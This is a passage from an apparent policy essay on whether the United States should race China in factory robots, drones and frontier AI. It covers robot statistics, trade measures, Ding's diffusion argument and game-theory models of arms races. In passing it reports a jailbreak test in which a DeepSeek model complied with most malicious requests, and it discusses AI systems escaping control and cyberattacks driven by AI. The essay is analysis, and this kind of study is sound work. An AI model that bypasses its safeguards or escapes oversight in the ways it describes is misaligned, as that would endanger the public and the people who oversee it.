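The United States can also offset its weakness by building ships abroad. ABC News' *Trump signs proclamations imposing new drone tariffs* (2026) reports that Trump ordered the Navy in August to allow this. South Korea and Japan are the obvious places to build, but their yards are within range of Chinese missiles, so this would work much better before a war than during one.

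Drones suit automation better than missiles because armies want huge numbers of nearly identical machines. The Pentagon plans to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. The plan is to cut the number of suppliers from 12 to 5 and the price per drone from $5,000 to $2,300. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *America should work fast and establish drone dominance* repeats a Ukrainian intelligence figure that Russia plans to make 7.3 million drones in 2026. If that figure is right, Russia plans to make about 43 times as many drones a year as the Pentagon plans to buy.

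Yet Russia is not a leader in factory robots. Ukraine also makes millions of drones, largely assembled by hand in small workshops from imported parts, many of them Chinese. A country that wants this many drones first needs a supply of cheap motors, batteries and circuit boards. In *Ending China's drone dominance with a made-in-America revival*, Roger Wicker, a Republican senator, stresses the need to rebuild supply chains for parts outside China and expects $2.5 billion of federal money to help. Robots could lower the cost of making those parts in America, so automation may matter more at the companies that make motors than at the company that assembles the drone.

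### Who is installing the robots

China has a very large and growing lead in the number of new robots. The figures below come from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, which summarises its World Robotics 2026 report, and from the federation's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*. Robot density is the number of working industrial robots for every 10,000 people employed in manufacturing. The latest densities for these countries are from 2024.

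| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robot density, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 166 |
| United States | About 38,500 | +12% | 307 |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 446 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,220 |
| Germany | Under 25,000 | −8% | 449 |

China installed 59 per cent of the world's new industrial robots, about nine times as many as the United States. But it ranks only 22nd in the world for robots per manufacturing employee, while the United States ranks eighth, because China has so many factory workers. It has around 2 million robots, and a density of 166 per 10,000 employees implies a manufacturing workforce of about 120 million, compared with fewer than 13 million in the United States.

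China and the United States each installed about 30 robots for every 10,000 workers in 2025. More of the American robots probably replaced old ones, so the number of robots per worker probably grew faster in China. In 2024 that number rose by 17 per cent in China and by 4 per cent in North America. If the United States matches the North American rate and both rates continue, China will overtake the United States around 2030.

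China's density is also less certain than its robot count. A year earlier, the federation had published a figure of 470 for 2023, which placed China third in the world, ahead of Germany. It then adopted new Chinese employment data that counted far more factory workers, and the density fell by about two-thirds. Anyone who cites the old figure as proof that Chinese factories are more automated than American ones is using a figure the federation has replaced.

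The number of robots in China is more relevant than robot density to how many weapons the country could make, because total output in a war depends on the whole stock of machines and people. Density is a better guide to how far a typical factory has automated. Neither measures how much AI the robots use, and many industrial robots just repeat a programmed movement.

### What the two governments are doing

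Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that Jane Heffner, the federation's president, credits China's modernisation to a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. In their 2023 "Robot+" plan, Chinese ministries aimed to double the country's robot density between 2020 and 2025. The strategy now directs AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a driver of growth. The manufacturing plan that accompanies AI Plus also calls for 100 high-quality industrial data sets and 500 typical applications by 2027. The data sets may be the more useful target, since a model needs thousands of pictures of welds to learn to spot a faulty one.

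Heffner's praise for national strategies deserves some caution. The federation represents robot makers, among others, and Heffner is also an executive at one, Teradyne Robotics (Popa, 2026, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*).

The United States has no equivalent strategy. It has traditionally left technology to the market, and the Pentagon has been one of the main backers of robot hardware, according to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Robotics Roadmaps from Around the World Spotlight of the Month*. Robot makers have lobbied for a national plan. SCSP, a think tank, wants one that would speed up adoption and end reliance on China, according to its *Memorandum for President Trump on a National Robotics Strategy*. Robotics 24/7's *Trump administration eyes national robotics strategy in effort to compete with China* relayed a report that the administration was considering an executive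 order on robotics in 2026. No order seems to have been issued by early December.

Trump has mostly acted through trade policy. In October 2026, after an investigation of more than a year, he declared that imports of robots and industrial machinery threatened national security. According to The Vanguard USA's *Trump picks trade talks over tariffs on robotics imports* (2026), his proclamation states that robots help automate the building of missiles, aircraft and ships, and that the defence industry relies on them to raise output in an emergency.

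But instead of imposing tariffs on them, Trump ordered officials to negotiate with trading partners and report within 180 days. He kept tariffs, quotas and a programme of investment incentives as later options. American manufacturers import most types of robot they use, so an immediate tariff would have made automation more expensive for the factories he wants to automate. Legal 500's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (2026) suggests that the talk of incentives could lead to a federal programme for American robot makers.

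Tariffs on metals have caused the same problem. In April Trump set a 50 per cent duty on steel, aluminium and copper products, but a temporary 15 per cent rate on fixed industrial machinery, according to the White House's *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper*. In June he offered foreign makers of capital equipment a 10 per cent rate if at least 85 per cent of its steel or aluminium came from the United States. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Updates Tariffs on Steel, Aluminum, and Copper Imports* (2026) presents these changes as a way to spur investment before they expire at the end of 2027. American factories still pay a tax on much of the machinery they import.

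The Federal Communications Commission went further in July and barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids and four-legged machines. Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) explains that the rule depends on where a robot is made, so it covers machines from allies too, although the Pentagon can grant exceptions. The commission warned that such robots could collect data for foreign intelligence services or be taken over remotely. These are reasonable fears about a machine that carries cameras around a factory. But they are reasons to buy fewer foreign robots, which conflicts with the argument for automating as fast as possible, at least until American companies can make enough robots themselves.

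### How much rivalry explains

South Korea has the most robots per worker in the world, about four times as many as America and seven times as many as China, and it is not competing to be a superpower. The International Federation of Robotics attributes this to the country's electronics and car industries, which have traditionally been the main buyers of robots. South Korea does face a threat from North Korea, but it did not automate its phone and car factories to keep up with North Korean industry. Singapore, Germany and Japan also have more robots per worker than either superpower.

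Ageing accounts for about a third of the differences in robot adoption between countries, according to estimates by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in *Demographics and Automation* (2022). They found that adoption rises where the population is ageing and middle-aged workers, who do much of the manual work in factories, become scarcer. China is ageing quickly, and the federation expects China's robot market to grow by 5 to 10 per cent a year until 2029, largely because of labour shortages.

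The breakdown of Chinese purchases by industry also looks commercial. Electronics companies installed 96,400 robots in 2025, carmakers 78,900 and the metal and machinery industry 78,700, together 72 per cent of the total. Installations in the food and drink industry fell by 37 per cent after rising by 86 per cent the year before, and in textiles they fell by 92 per cent. Businesses buy robots in this uneven way when their orders rise and fall. The drop in textiles would be hard to explain if the state had ordered every factory to automate for the sake of national power.

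Purchases in metal and machinery, the industry closest to arms production, grew by 44 per cent, the fastest of the three industries. A supporter of the race argument could cite this growth, and it is worth watching, but the published totals combine arms factories with makers of many civilian products.

Government support makes the motives for automation harder to separate, because a factory owner may buy a robot to save on wages while an official subsidises it to make China self-reliant. Rivalry with the US probably explains more of the official's motive than the owner's. Rivalry also has less effect than one might expect on which robots Chinese companies buy. Chinese suppliers' share of their home market fell from 57 to 55 per cent in 2025, because foreign suppliers' sales grew faster.

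In the United States, rivalry with China seems to influence where companies build factories more than whether those factories have robots. A company that moves production home because of tariffs or fear of depending on China faces high American wages and will want robots to keep costs down. The federation expects such moves to increase demand for robots. To that extent, Carroll, the Path Robotics executive who wanted automation to keep pace with China, is right that expanding American manufacturing requires automation. But an American factory owner would have the same reason to automate if the cheaper competitor were in Mexico.

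### Jeffrey Ding and the spread of technology

Automation could decide the rivalry between the US and China even if the rivalry does not cause automation. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the most developed case that it could in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which improve work across many industries. He argues that a country rises by spreading such a technology through its whole economy more thoroughly than its rivals do. The usual theory is that a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries.

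The United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across many kinds of manufacturing, even though Germany led in chemistry, one of the most advanced industries of the time. Ding gives more credit to a broad supply of ordinary mechanical engineers than to a few brilliant scientists. A century later, many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them because it led in consumer electronics and important kinds of computer chips. It did not, and Ding's explanation is that American businesses used computers more widely and had more people trained to help them do it.

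This supports the race argument's concern with adoption. If Ding is right, a country that leads in AI models but leaves them in laboratories could lose to one that uses slightly worse models in every industry. China's robot density also fits his earlier work, *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2023), in which he argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. China buys most of the world's new robots, but its average factory is still less automated than an American one.

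In Ding's cases, though, starting a year earlier made little difference. The technologies took decades to spread, and the winner was the country with enough trained people to adapt them to thousands of different businesses. The economic historian Paul David explained this slow spread in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). American factory owners at first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts, which brought modest gains. The large gains came mostly in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

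On Ding's account, training engineers and technicians would do more for American power than a deadline for installing robots. An AI system for a factory needs sensors, data from that factory and staff who know what to do when it fails. AI may still spread faster than electricity did, since a company can download a model overnight. Ding also has only three industrial revolutions to draw on, and he explains long-term economic leadership, which may not decide a war in 2028.

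### Whether every factory should automate

In 2018, Tesla was struggling to build its Model 3 car. It had installed so many robots and conveyors that they slowed production, and it removed a complicated conveyor system. Elon Musk called excessive automation a mistake and wrote that "humans are underrated".

General Motors had made a similar mistake on a larger scale. It spent tens of billions of dollars on robots and new plants in the 1980s, yet one of its best factories was an old one in California that it ran jointly with Toyota. That plant had kept many of its previous workers and added little automation. *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) reported that it needed 19 hours to assemble a car, while a conventional General Motors plant in Massachusetts needed 31. The California plant was faster because of how Toyota organised the work. Tesla later bought the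 plant and had its trouble with robots there.

Adidas opened highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States. In 2019 it announced that it would close both, and it moved some of the technology to its suppliers in Asia. Shoes change with fashion, robots handle their soft materials badly, and the suppliers who made most of the company's shoes were already in Asia.

Robots can be a good investment despite these failures. *Robots and Firms* (2021), a study of Spanish manufacturers by Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka, found that those that adopted robots raised output by 20 to 25 per cent within four years. But the adopters were already larger and more productive than the others, so a small workshop that bought a robot because of a government target could not expect the same result. Robots have also improved since Musk's difficulties. The federation reports that better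 machine vision and easier programming are making them worthwhile for new kinds of customers, so the number of factories that should automate is growing, though it is still far from all of them.

The best American evidence on AI itself comes from *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, which used Census Bureau data on tens of thousands of manufacturers in 2017 and 2021. It found that productivity tends to fall after a company adopts AI and recover later, a pattern economists call a J-curve. The fall was about 1.3 percentage points in a simple comparison, but around 60 after correcting for the kinds of companies that choose AI. Because the estimate depends so heavily on the method, it is a poor guide to the size of the loss. Older companies had the largest losses in productivity, partly because they dropped good management practices as they adopted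 AI. Companies that had adopted AI earlier did better over time.

The data end before ChatGPT appeared, and newer models may be easier to install. Other studies are more favourable. For example, Dirk Czarnitzki and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity* (2023) that German firms using AI were more productive than similar firms without it, though their sample included services as well as manufacturing.

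Because adopting AI can temporarily lower a factory's output, a government has good reason to start early if a war is ten years away. If the war might come in two years, pushing all its missile and drone factories to adopt AI at once would risk lowering their output just when it needed the weapons. It would do better to try the new system on one production line and keep the others running.

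## Whether a lead is worth the risk of hurrying

Premise 3 is that falling behind would be worse than deploying AI systems too early. Whether that is true depends on which technology a country falls behind in. The people who defend the premise most fully have in mind AI models so capable that the first country to control them might stay ahead for good, rather than welding robots or drones.

### The case for a lead

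As Mateusz notes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for an advantage large enough to allow complete world domination. In 2024, Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would provide one.

Aschenbrenner compares a lead in AI to the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the coalition barely matched it in numbers. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and in a 100-hour ground war it destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years in AI would be worth as much as the coalition's lead. He thinks the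 leading country could then find a rival's nuclear submarines, sabotage its missiles with tiny drones and shoot down any that it still managed to launch.

The case also depends on which country automates first. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who may refuse orders or join a coup. Robots that obeyed one leader would remove that limit, so a dictatorship might become permanent. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) applies the same reasoning to China, where the security services already use facial recognition to control the population of Xinjiang. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, which it thinks could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

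Such a lead could also leave time for safety. A country two years ahead can stop for six months to test its systems and still be in front. Aschenbrenner calls this "cashing in" part of the lead, and thinks a country only two months ahead could not do it. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. When US government testers used a common trick for getting round a model's safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

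Anthropic competes with the companies that tighter chip controls would hurt, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the argument is serious, and it should trouble the people who most fear AI, because on this view hurrying now makes it possible to be cautious later.

### How long a lead has to be

The American lead in 2026 was about four to eight months. That is much closer to the two months that Aschenbrenner considers useless for safety than to the two years he considers healthy.

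Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give several reasons why a lead may be hard to widen. An AI system might let its owner dominate a rival many generations behind, but not one a single generation behind. Rivals can also train their models on the leading model's answers, or steal that model outright. The paper puts AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can stop a determined attack by a powerful state. If that is still right, an American laboratory could pay to develop an advance and China could have it soon afterwards.

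Mateusz asks what the United States would do with a large but not decisive lead. In the 1950s it was well ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons but did not attack to stay ahead. It was also far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, yet it failed to secure the governments it wanted there. If the United States would not use force to stop China from catching up, it would need another way to keep its lead, and advocates of racing seldom describe one.

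The best reply from those who favor hurrying is that leads in AI may compound, a possibility that *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also raises. Anthropic stresses the role of chips, because more chips allow more experiments, which turn up better algorithms. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a point beyond which the leader could keep its advantage indefinitely. Aschenbrenner thinks even a few months' lead could be decisive if AI improved itself fast enough.

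This reply is stronger than it was in 2024, because AI has begun to speed up its own development. So far, though, the gap between the two countries has narrowed at times and widened at others, and a lead that was about to become permanent ought to be growing more steadily.

A short lead can still be valuable. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one. Months of exposure to such attacks could do great damage, but the United States could recover from it, whereas it could not recover if China had a decisive strategic advantage.

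### Whether being first matters most

Ding replied to Anthropic about two weeks later in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI. He objects most strongly to Anthropic's claim that a government can put a new AI capability into the field in "weeks, not years". He again points out that earlier technologies took decades to spread, and adds that electricity changed armies just as slowly, mainly through communications, transport and logistics.

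Even a software company needs time to adjust to AI. OpenAI had three engineers build a product without writing any of the code by hand. For a while they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and their main job changed from writing code to designing the conditions for AI agents to write it. Ding asks how long the same adjustment would take across an entire army or economy.

He also doubts that China would pull ahead if its models were as good as America's. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, although China has large cloud companies of its own. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, chip controls become harder to justify, because they encourage China to build its own chip industry and it would have time to do so.

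One of Ding's readers complained that he barely considers that AI might rapidly improve itself. The objection is fair, because AI could speed up its own development in a way that electricity did not. Some uses of AI already spread quickly. With early access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Attackers with such a model could presumably move just as fast, because hacking needs no new factories and little new equipment. Ding also called AI in drones overhyped, but Ukraine's use of AI-guided drones has grown a great deal since.

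His argument is strong for factories and for most of what armies do, but weak for cyberattacks. Anthropic partly accepts it, conceding that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. But if faster adoption can cancel out a lead, being a few months late with a model is less disastrous than premise 3 requires.

### What hurrying adds to the danger

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) respond directly to Aschenbrenner, warning that a country that races might lose, provoke a war, or build something nobody can control. The risk of losing is easy to overlook. If China isn't yet racing to build superintelligence, an American push could persuade it to start, and the United States might not win.

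A race could lead to war, because a government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to strike first. Rendall and colleagues are cautious about how likely this is, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one of them attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. The danger would be greatest if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

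Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing raises the risk of losing control of AI. If racing makes AI development twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Safety tests are also much less useful in a race, since discovering that a model is dangerous helps little if the developer feels unable to stop.

The fourth danger is that whoever controlled a system that could defeat any foreign army, whether a company or part of the security services, would have the same power over other Americans. Rendall and colleagues mention this only in passing, but Katzke and Futerman (2024) treat it as one of their three main objections in *The Manhattan Trap*. A hurried and secret project would give Congress and the courts little chance to set limits, which is awkward for people who want to race in order to protect democracy. They can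 answer that American institutions would still restrain such power better than a one-party state would. That is probably true, but hurry and secrecy would weaken those institutions when the country most needed them.

Supporters have two good replies about safety. One is that researchers learn most from the most capable models and can use them as assistants, so slowing development also slows safety research. The other, from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), is that waiting doesn't protect a country in an AI race as it does in a nuclear standoff, where the ability to retaliate keeps it fairly safe. If the leader in AI loses control of its system, the country that held back suffers too. A government that considers itself more careful than its rival therefore has a reason to try to win the race. But this assumes that the rival's speed and care are fixed. If China is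 hurrying partly because the United States is, an American delay makes a Chinese accident less likely.

The safety case also assumes that the leader would use some of its lead for safety. Trump opposed the idea when Amodei proposed it. He might decide differently after a worse scare, and so might another president, but a lead adds nothing to safety while the government that holds it refuses to slow down.

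### Whether the prize defeats the race

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would let its owner overpower every rival, and that governments understand this. They argue that these assumptions make racing self-defeating. China would have to treat an American project as a threat to its survival. It could steal the research, in which case the United States would gain no lead. If American security prevented the theft, China might attack.

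They see only three ways for the United States to escape this trap. China might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no Chinese rival to beat. The United States might keep the project secret, which would be very difficult given the size of the data centres. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and neither side would have time for safety.

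The same assumptions make an accident worse, because if no army could resist the system, none could stop it once it escaped control. They also make an accident more likely. Rivals would have no time to catch up only if the system's abilities jumped very suddenly, and a sudden jump leaves engineers the least time to test their controls.

The argument's weak point is its assumption about how well governments understand AI. A real government may understand AI well enough to compete over it but not well enough to go to war over it, so the leader might finish the race unharmed. Aschenbrenner admits that the incentives for first strikes would be tremendous. He proposes offering China a deal once an American victory is certain. The United States would leave China's internal affairs alone and share the peaceful benefits of AI, and China would accept limits on AI weapons and common safety rules. But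 China would have to trust a country that was about to become strong enough to break the deal without consequences.

Katzke and Futerman apply their argument only to superintelligence. They think the United States can seek a general lead in technology without racing to build superintelligence, so the trap they describe is not a reason to avoid buying factory robots or interceptor drones.

### Cooperation as the alternative

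Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even a purely self-interested country would do better to cooperate than to race. Once the dangers are fully counted and a decisive lead looks doubtful, the main reason left for racing is that the other side will race anyway. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain the other side will race, which is a large gap because many supporters of racing are certain of this.

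They think this certainty is unjustified. When they wrote in 2025, governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between the two countries, and many leading models were free to download. The Pentagon has since requested an AI arsenal and Alibaba has decided to keep Qwen 4 closed, which weakens some of this evidence.

Some kinds of cooperation require very little trust. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them too. The United States and China could likewise share methods for keeping AI under control, since neither country gains if the other loses control of its systems.

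Limits on the models themselves would be much harder to agree on. Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". In the 1980s each superpower had thousands of nuclear warheads, so neither could have gained much by secretly building a few more. If a few months' lead in AI could decide everything, secretly racing ahead would be far more tempting. This is a strong objection to a treaty that relies on promises, though not to sharing safety methods, and it is a good reason to ask how well each side could check the other's compliance.

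Anthropic also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks they would go best if the United States had a large lead. Ding replies that the tighter chip controls meant to produce that lead would make cooperation harder.

### A late robot, a late swarm and a late model

Hurrying makes sense when the losses it is likely to prevent are greater than the losses it is likely to cause. The answer differs for each of the three contests.

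A factory that automates a year late loses some sales and pays more in wages, but it can still buy robots the next year, when they will probably be better. Automating too early also does limited damage, such as a year of lower output. The losses become lasting if suppliers close and skilled workers leave the trade, as happened in American shipbuilding. A national rush is justified only if war will come after the new robots become productive but before a slower country could catch up, and if arms production is limited by a shortage of robots rather than a shortage of orders.

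A country that deploys a drone swarm late can lose lives and territory. Russia and Ukraine have each answered the other's new drones within months, and Aschenbrenner himself accepts that a country can make up for a lag in one or two ordinary weapons with strengths elsewhere. But Taiwan could lose a short war before it caught up. Suppose the chance of war in the coming year is 2 per cent, and waiting a year to test a swarm properly would raise the chance of losing that war by 5 percentage points. Waiting would then add a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a war. Deploying the swarm early is worthwhile only if it adds less than that to the risk of an equally bad disaster, such as software starting a war by mistake.

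A system that only shoots down incoming drones could probably pass that test, but it would be very hard to show the same for software allowed to fire on enemy ships without approval. Once a war has begun, the acceptable risk in this example rises from one in 1,000 to one in 20, which helps explain why Ukraine is right to take chances that a country at peace should not.

With a frontier model, one of the most capable in the world, the harm from falling behind a rival or losing control of the AI could be permanent. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that countries are generally very slow to change their strategic defences. If AI began producing new ways to defeat those defences every few months, a country that was late might never repair the damage, but nobody could undo a loss of control either.

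Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence. It estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the system if it goes ahead, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead if it holds back. It considers Chinese dominance exactly as bad as a loss of control, so on these assumptions it should go ahead.

The answer can change if losing control is worse than Chinese dominance, as it would be if it caused human extinction. Suppose China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its system. Holding back then means a 2 per cent chance of lost control and an 18 per cent chance of Chinese dominance. If losing control is k times as bad as Chinese dominance, going ahead is better only when 10k is less than 2k + 18, that is, when k is below 2.25. The table repeats the calculation for a more careless China.

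| Chance that China would lose control of its system | Going ahead is better if losing control is |
|---|---|
| 10% | Less than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance |
| 25% | Less than 3 times as bad |
| 40% | Less than 6 times as bad |
| 50% or more | Any number of times as bad |

Someone who dreads an accident can therefore still reasonably favour hurrying if they think China would be reckless. They should hold back if they think both countries would be about equally careful and that extinction would be many times worse than Chinese rule. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses surveys of AI researchers to put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent. If that figure is used for both countries, the limit in the first row falls from 2.25 to about 1.4.

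The example also makes the case for hurrying look stronger, because it assumes the United States is already at the finish line. If the race still had years to run, the country could lose despite hurrying, or cause a war by doing so.

The 20 per cent matters as much as any other number. If American restraint or an agreement cut the chance of China building superintelligence to 10 per cent, and China was as careful as the United States, going ahead would be the worse choice as long as losing control was even slightly worse than Chinese dominance. For frontier models, then, premise 3 requires a rival that is likely to go ahead whatever the United States does, or one so careless that its success would probably end in disaster.

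## When rivals race and when they hold back

According to premise 4, neither side can count on the other to hold back. People who make the race argument usually attribute this to the rival's ambition. But two governments can also race out of fear, even when neither wants to dominate the other and both would rather stop. A frightened rival might slow down if it felt safe, whereas an ambitious one would take advantage of the other side's pause.

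### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explained how fear alone can drive an arms race. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. A homeowner can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors, but states rarely have such harmless options. Before 1914, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, Britain saw it as a threat. Neither government could guarantee how its successors would use the ships.

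Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence. If stopping an attack costs less than mounting one, a state can restore its safety by adding fewer arms than its rival added. In Richardson's terms, k is low, and the build-up dies away. If attacking is cheaper, or whoever strikes first wins, a state has to react to the first ambiguous sign of danger.

The dilemma also worsens when defensive and offensive arms look alike. A coastal fort is clearly defensive because it can't be moved to attack another country. Where such defences work well, states that only want to protect themselves can recognise one another by what they buy. They also get warning of an attack, because a state planning one must first acquire different weapons. The United States and Japan relied on this distinction in 1922. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's,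 and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan could then defend its home waters but could not expect to beat the American fleet far from them. The Americans refused to include Hawaii, since defences there posed no threat to Japan.

Little of this help is available with software. A program that finds flaws in a country's own networks, so that engineers can repair them, will also find flaws in an enemy's. Software that coordinates drones guarding a harbour could also coordinate an attack on one, and satellite photographs cannot show the difference. Rendall and colleagues add that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting". A government therefore has trouble telling what its rival's AI is for and how much of it there is, so a cautious one will plan for the worst.

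A weapon's hardware can still reassure rivals a little, since a short-range interceptor drone can't reach a city across an ocean, whatever software it runs. But even defences can alarm a nuclear power if they might one day stop its missiles.

Governments act on their beliefs about weapons, which are sometimes wrong. Bismarck's quick victories convinced European leaders that attackers had the advantage, so before 1914 they armed fast and planned to strike first. But once the war began, trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage. If American and Chinese leaders believe that a short lead in AI is decisive, they will race for it even if it isn't.

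### One table, three games

A 1903 British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. It compared three outcomes: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both do. Britain looked worst off if only Russia built, so the memorandum favoured building. Jervis points out that it omitted a fourth outcome, in which neither builds.

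The race argument often has the same gap. In the table below, each government either races or holds back, and a higher number is better for the government that receives it. The three columns differ only in how much racing damages both countries.

| | No accident risk | Both lose 3 if anyone races | Both lose 3 if one races, 5 if both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
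| Only one races | Racer 5, rival 0 | Racer 2, rival −3 | Racer 2, rival −3 |
| Both race | 1 each | −2 each | −4 each |
| Best choice if the rival holds back | Race | Hold back | Hold back |
| Best choice if the rival races | Race | Race | Hold back |

With no accident risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Racing earns a side 5 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Promises to hold back don't help, because a government that believed its rival's promise would gain even more by breaking its own.

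Now suppose racing can cause an accident that hurts both countries, such as a war that software starts by mistake or an AI system that nobody can control. The expected loss to each country is 3 whenever either one races. Racing alone now earns only 2, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. This is a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by matching the other's choice to race or hold back. The name comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can trap a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each hunter prefers stag to rabbit, and chases a passing rabbit only if he fears that somebody else will.

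If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back earns 3p − 3(1 − p) on average and racing earns 2p − 2(1 − p), so holding back is at least as good when p is 50 per cent or more. A bigger accident lowers this threshold. If both countries lost 5 whenever anyone raced, it would be 25 per cent, and with a loss of 11 it would be 10 per cent. The threshold never falls to zero, because a country that is sure its rival will race faces the same accident either way, and by racing it avoids losing the race as well.

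That changes if two racers are sufficiently more dangerous than one. In the last column, mutual racing lowers each side's payoff by 5, leaving each with −4. A country that holds back alone gets −3, so holding back is best whatever the rival does. Each government would stop racing even without a treaty or trust in the other.

How much danger a second racer adds depends on how the race ends. Suppose each racing project has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each country loses 30. With one racer, each country's expected loss is 3. With two, the chance that at least one project causes the catastrophe is 19 per cent, so the expected loss rises to 5.7. Restraint is the best choice whenever that loss is above 4. But if the race ends as soon as one side finishes, only the winner's system can go wrong, and the second racer adds danger mainly by making the first one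 hurry.

Danger may also come almost entirely from both countries racing at once, as when two automated fleets face each other at sea. If the danger to each country is only 1 when one races and 5 when both do, each wants to race if the other holds back, and to hold back if the other races. Game theorists call this Chicken. Each side gains by convincing the other that it will never stop, so a public vow to keep racing may be a bargaining move and is weak evidence of what a government would do.

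Analysts disagree about which game the United States and China are playing. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model match 604 AI risks involving several parties to six standard games, and each risk fitted about three games on average. They told the model to be inclusive, so three may be too many, but the result is a good reason to distrust anyone who presents one game as obviously right. Their example of two countries developing autonomous weapons is a prisoner's dilemma because they assume that each country's best outcome is to build the weapons alone. The same situation would be a stag hunt for a government that feared an accidental war more than it valued a lead in the air.

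Competition over factory robots doesn't fit any of these games well. Both countries can get richer when both automate, so neither has much reason to want mutual restraint. Competition over frontier models is closer to the stag hunt, at least for governments that take the danger of losing control seriously.

Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited (the 0 or −3 in the table) was the main driver of the security dilemma. A country that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. If the payoff for holding back alone were −2.5 instead of −3 in the middle column, restraint would need only a 33 per cent chance that the rival held back too. Secure networks, full stockpiles and nuclear forces that can survive a first strike all reduce the harm from being cheated. Two large nuclear powers therefore have more room for restraint than Ukraine has.

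When the United States was deciding whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb, the two sides of the debate disagreed about how dangerous it would be if the Soviet Union got ahead. Opponents of the rush thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to withstand a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

### Trading safety for speed

Besides choosing whether to race or stop, governments and companies can choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.6, its AI works with probability 0.6 and causes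 a disaster for everyone with probability 0.4.

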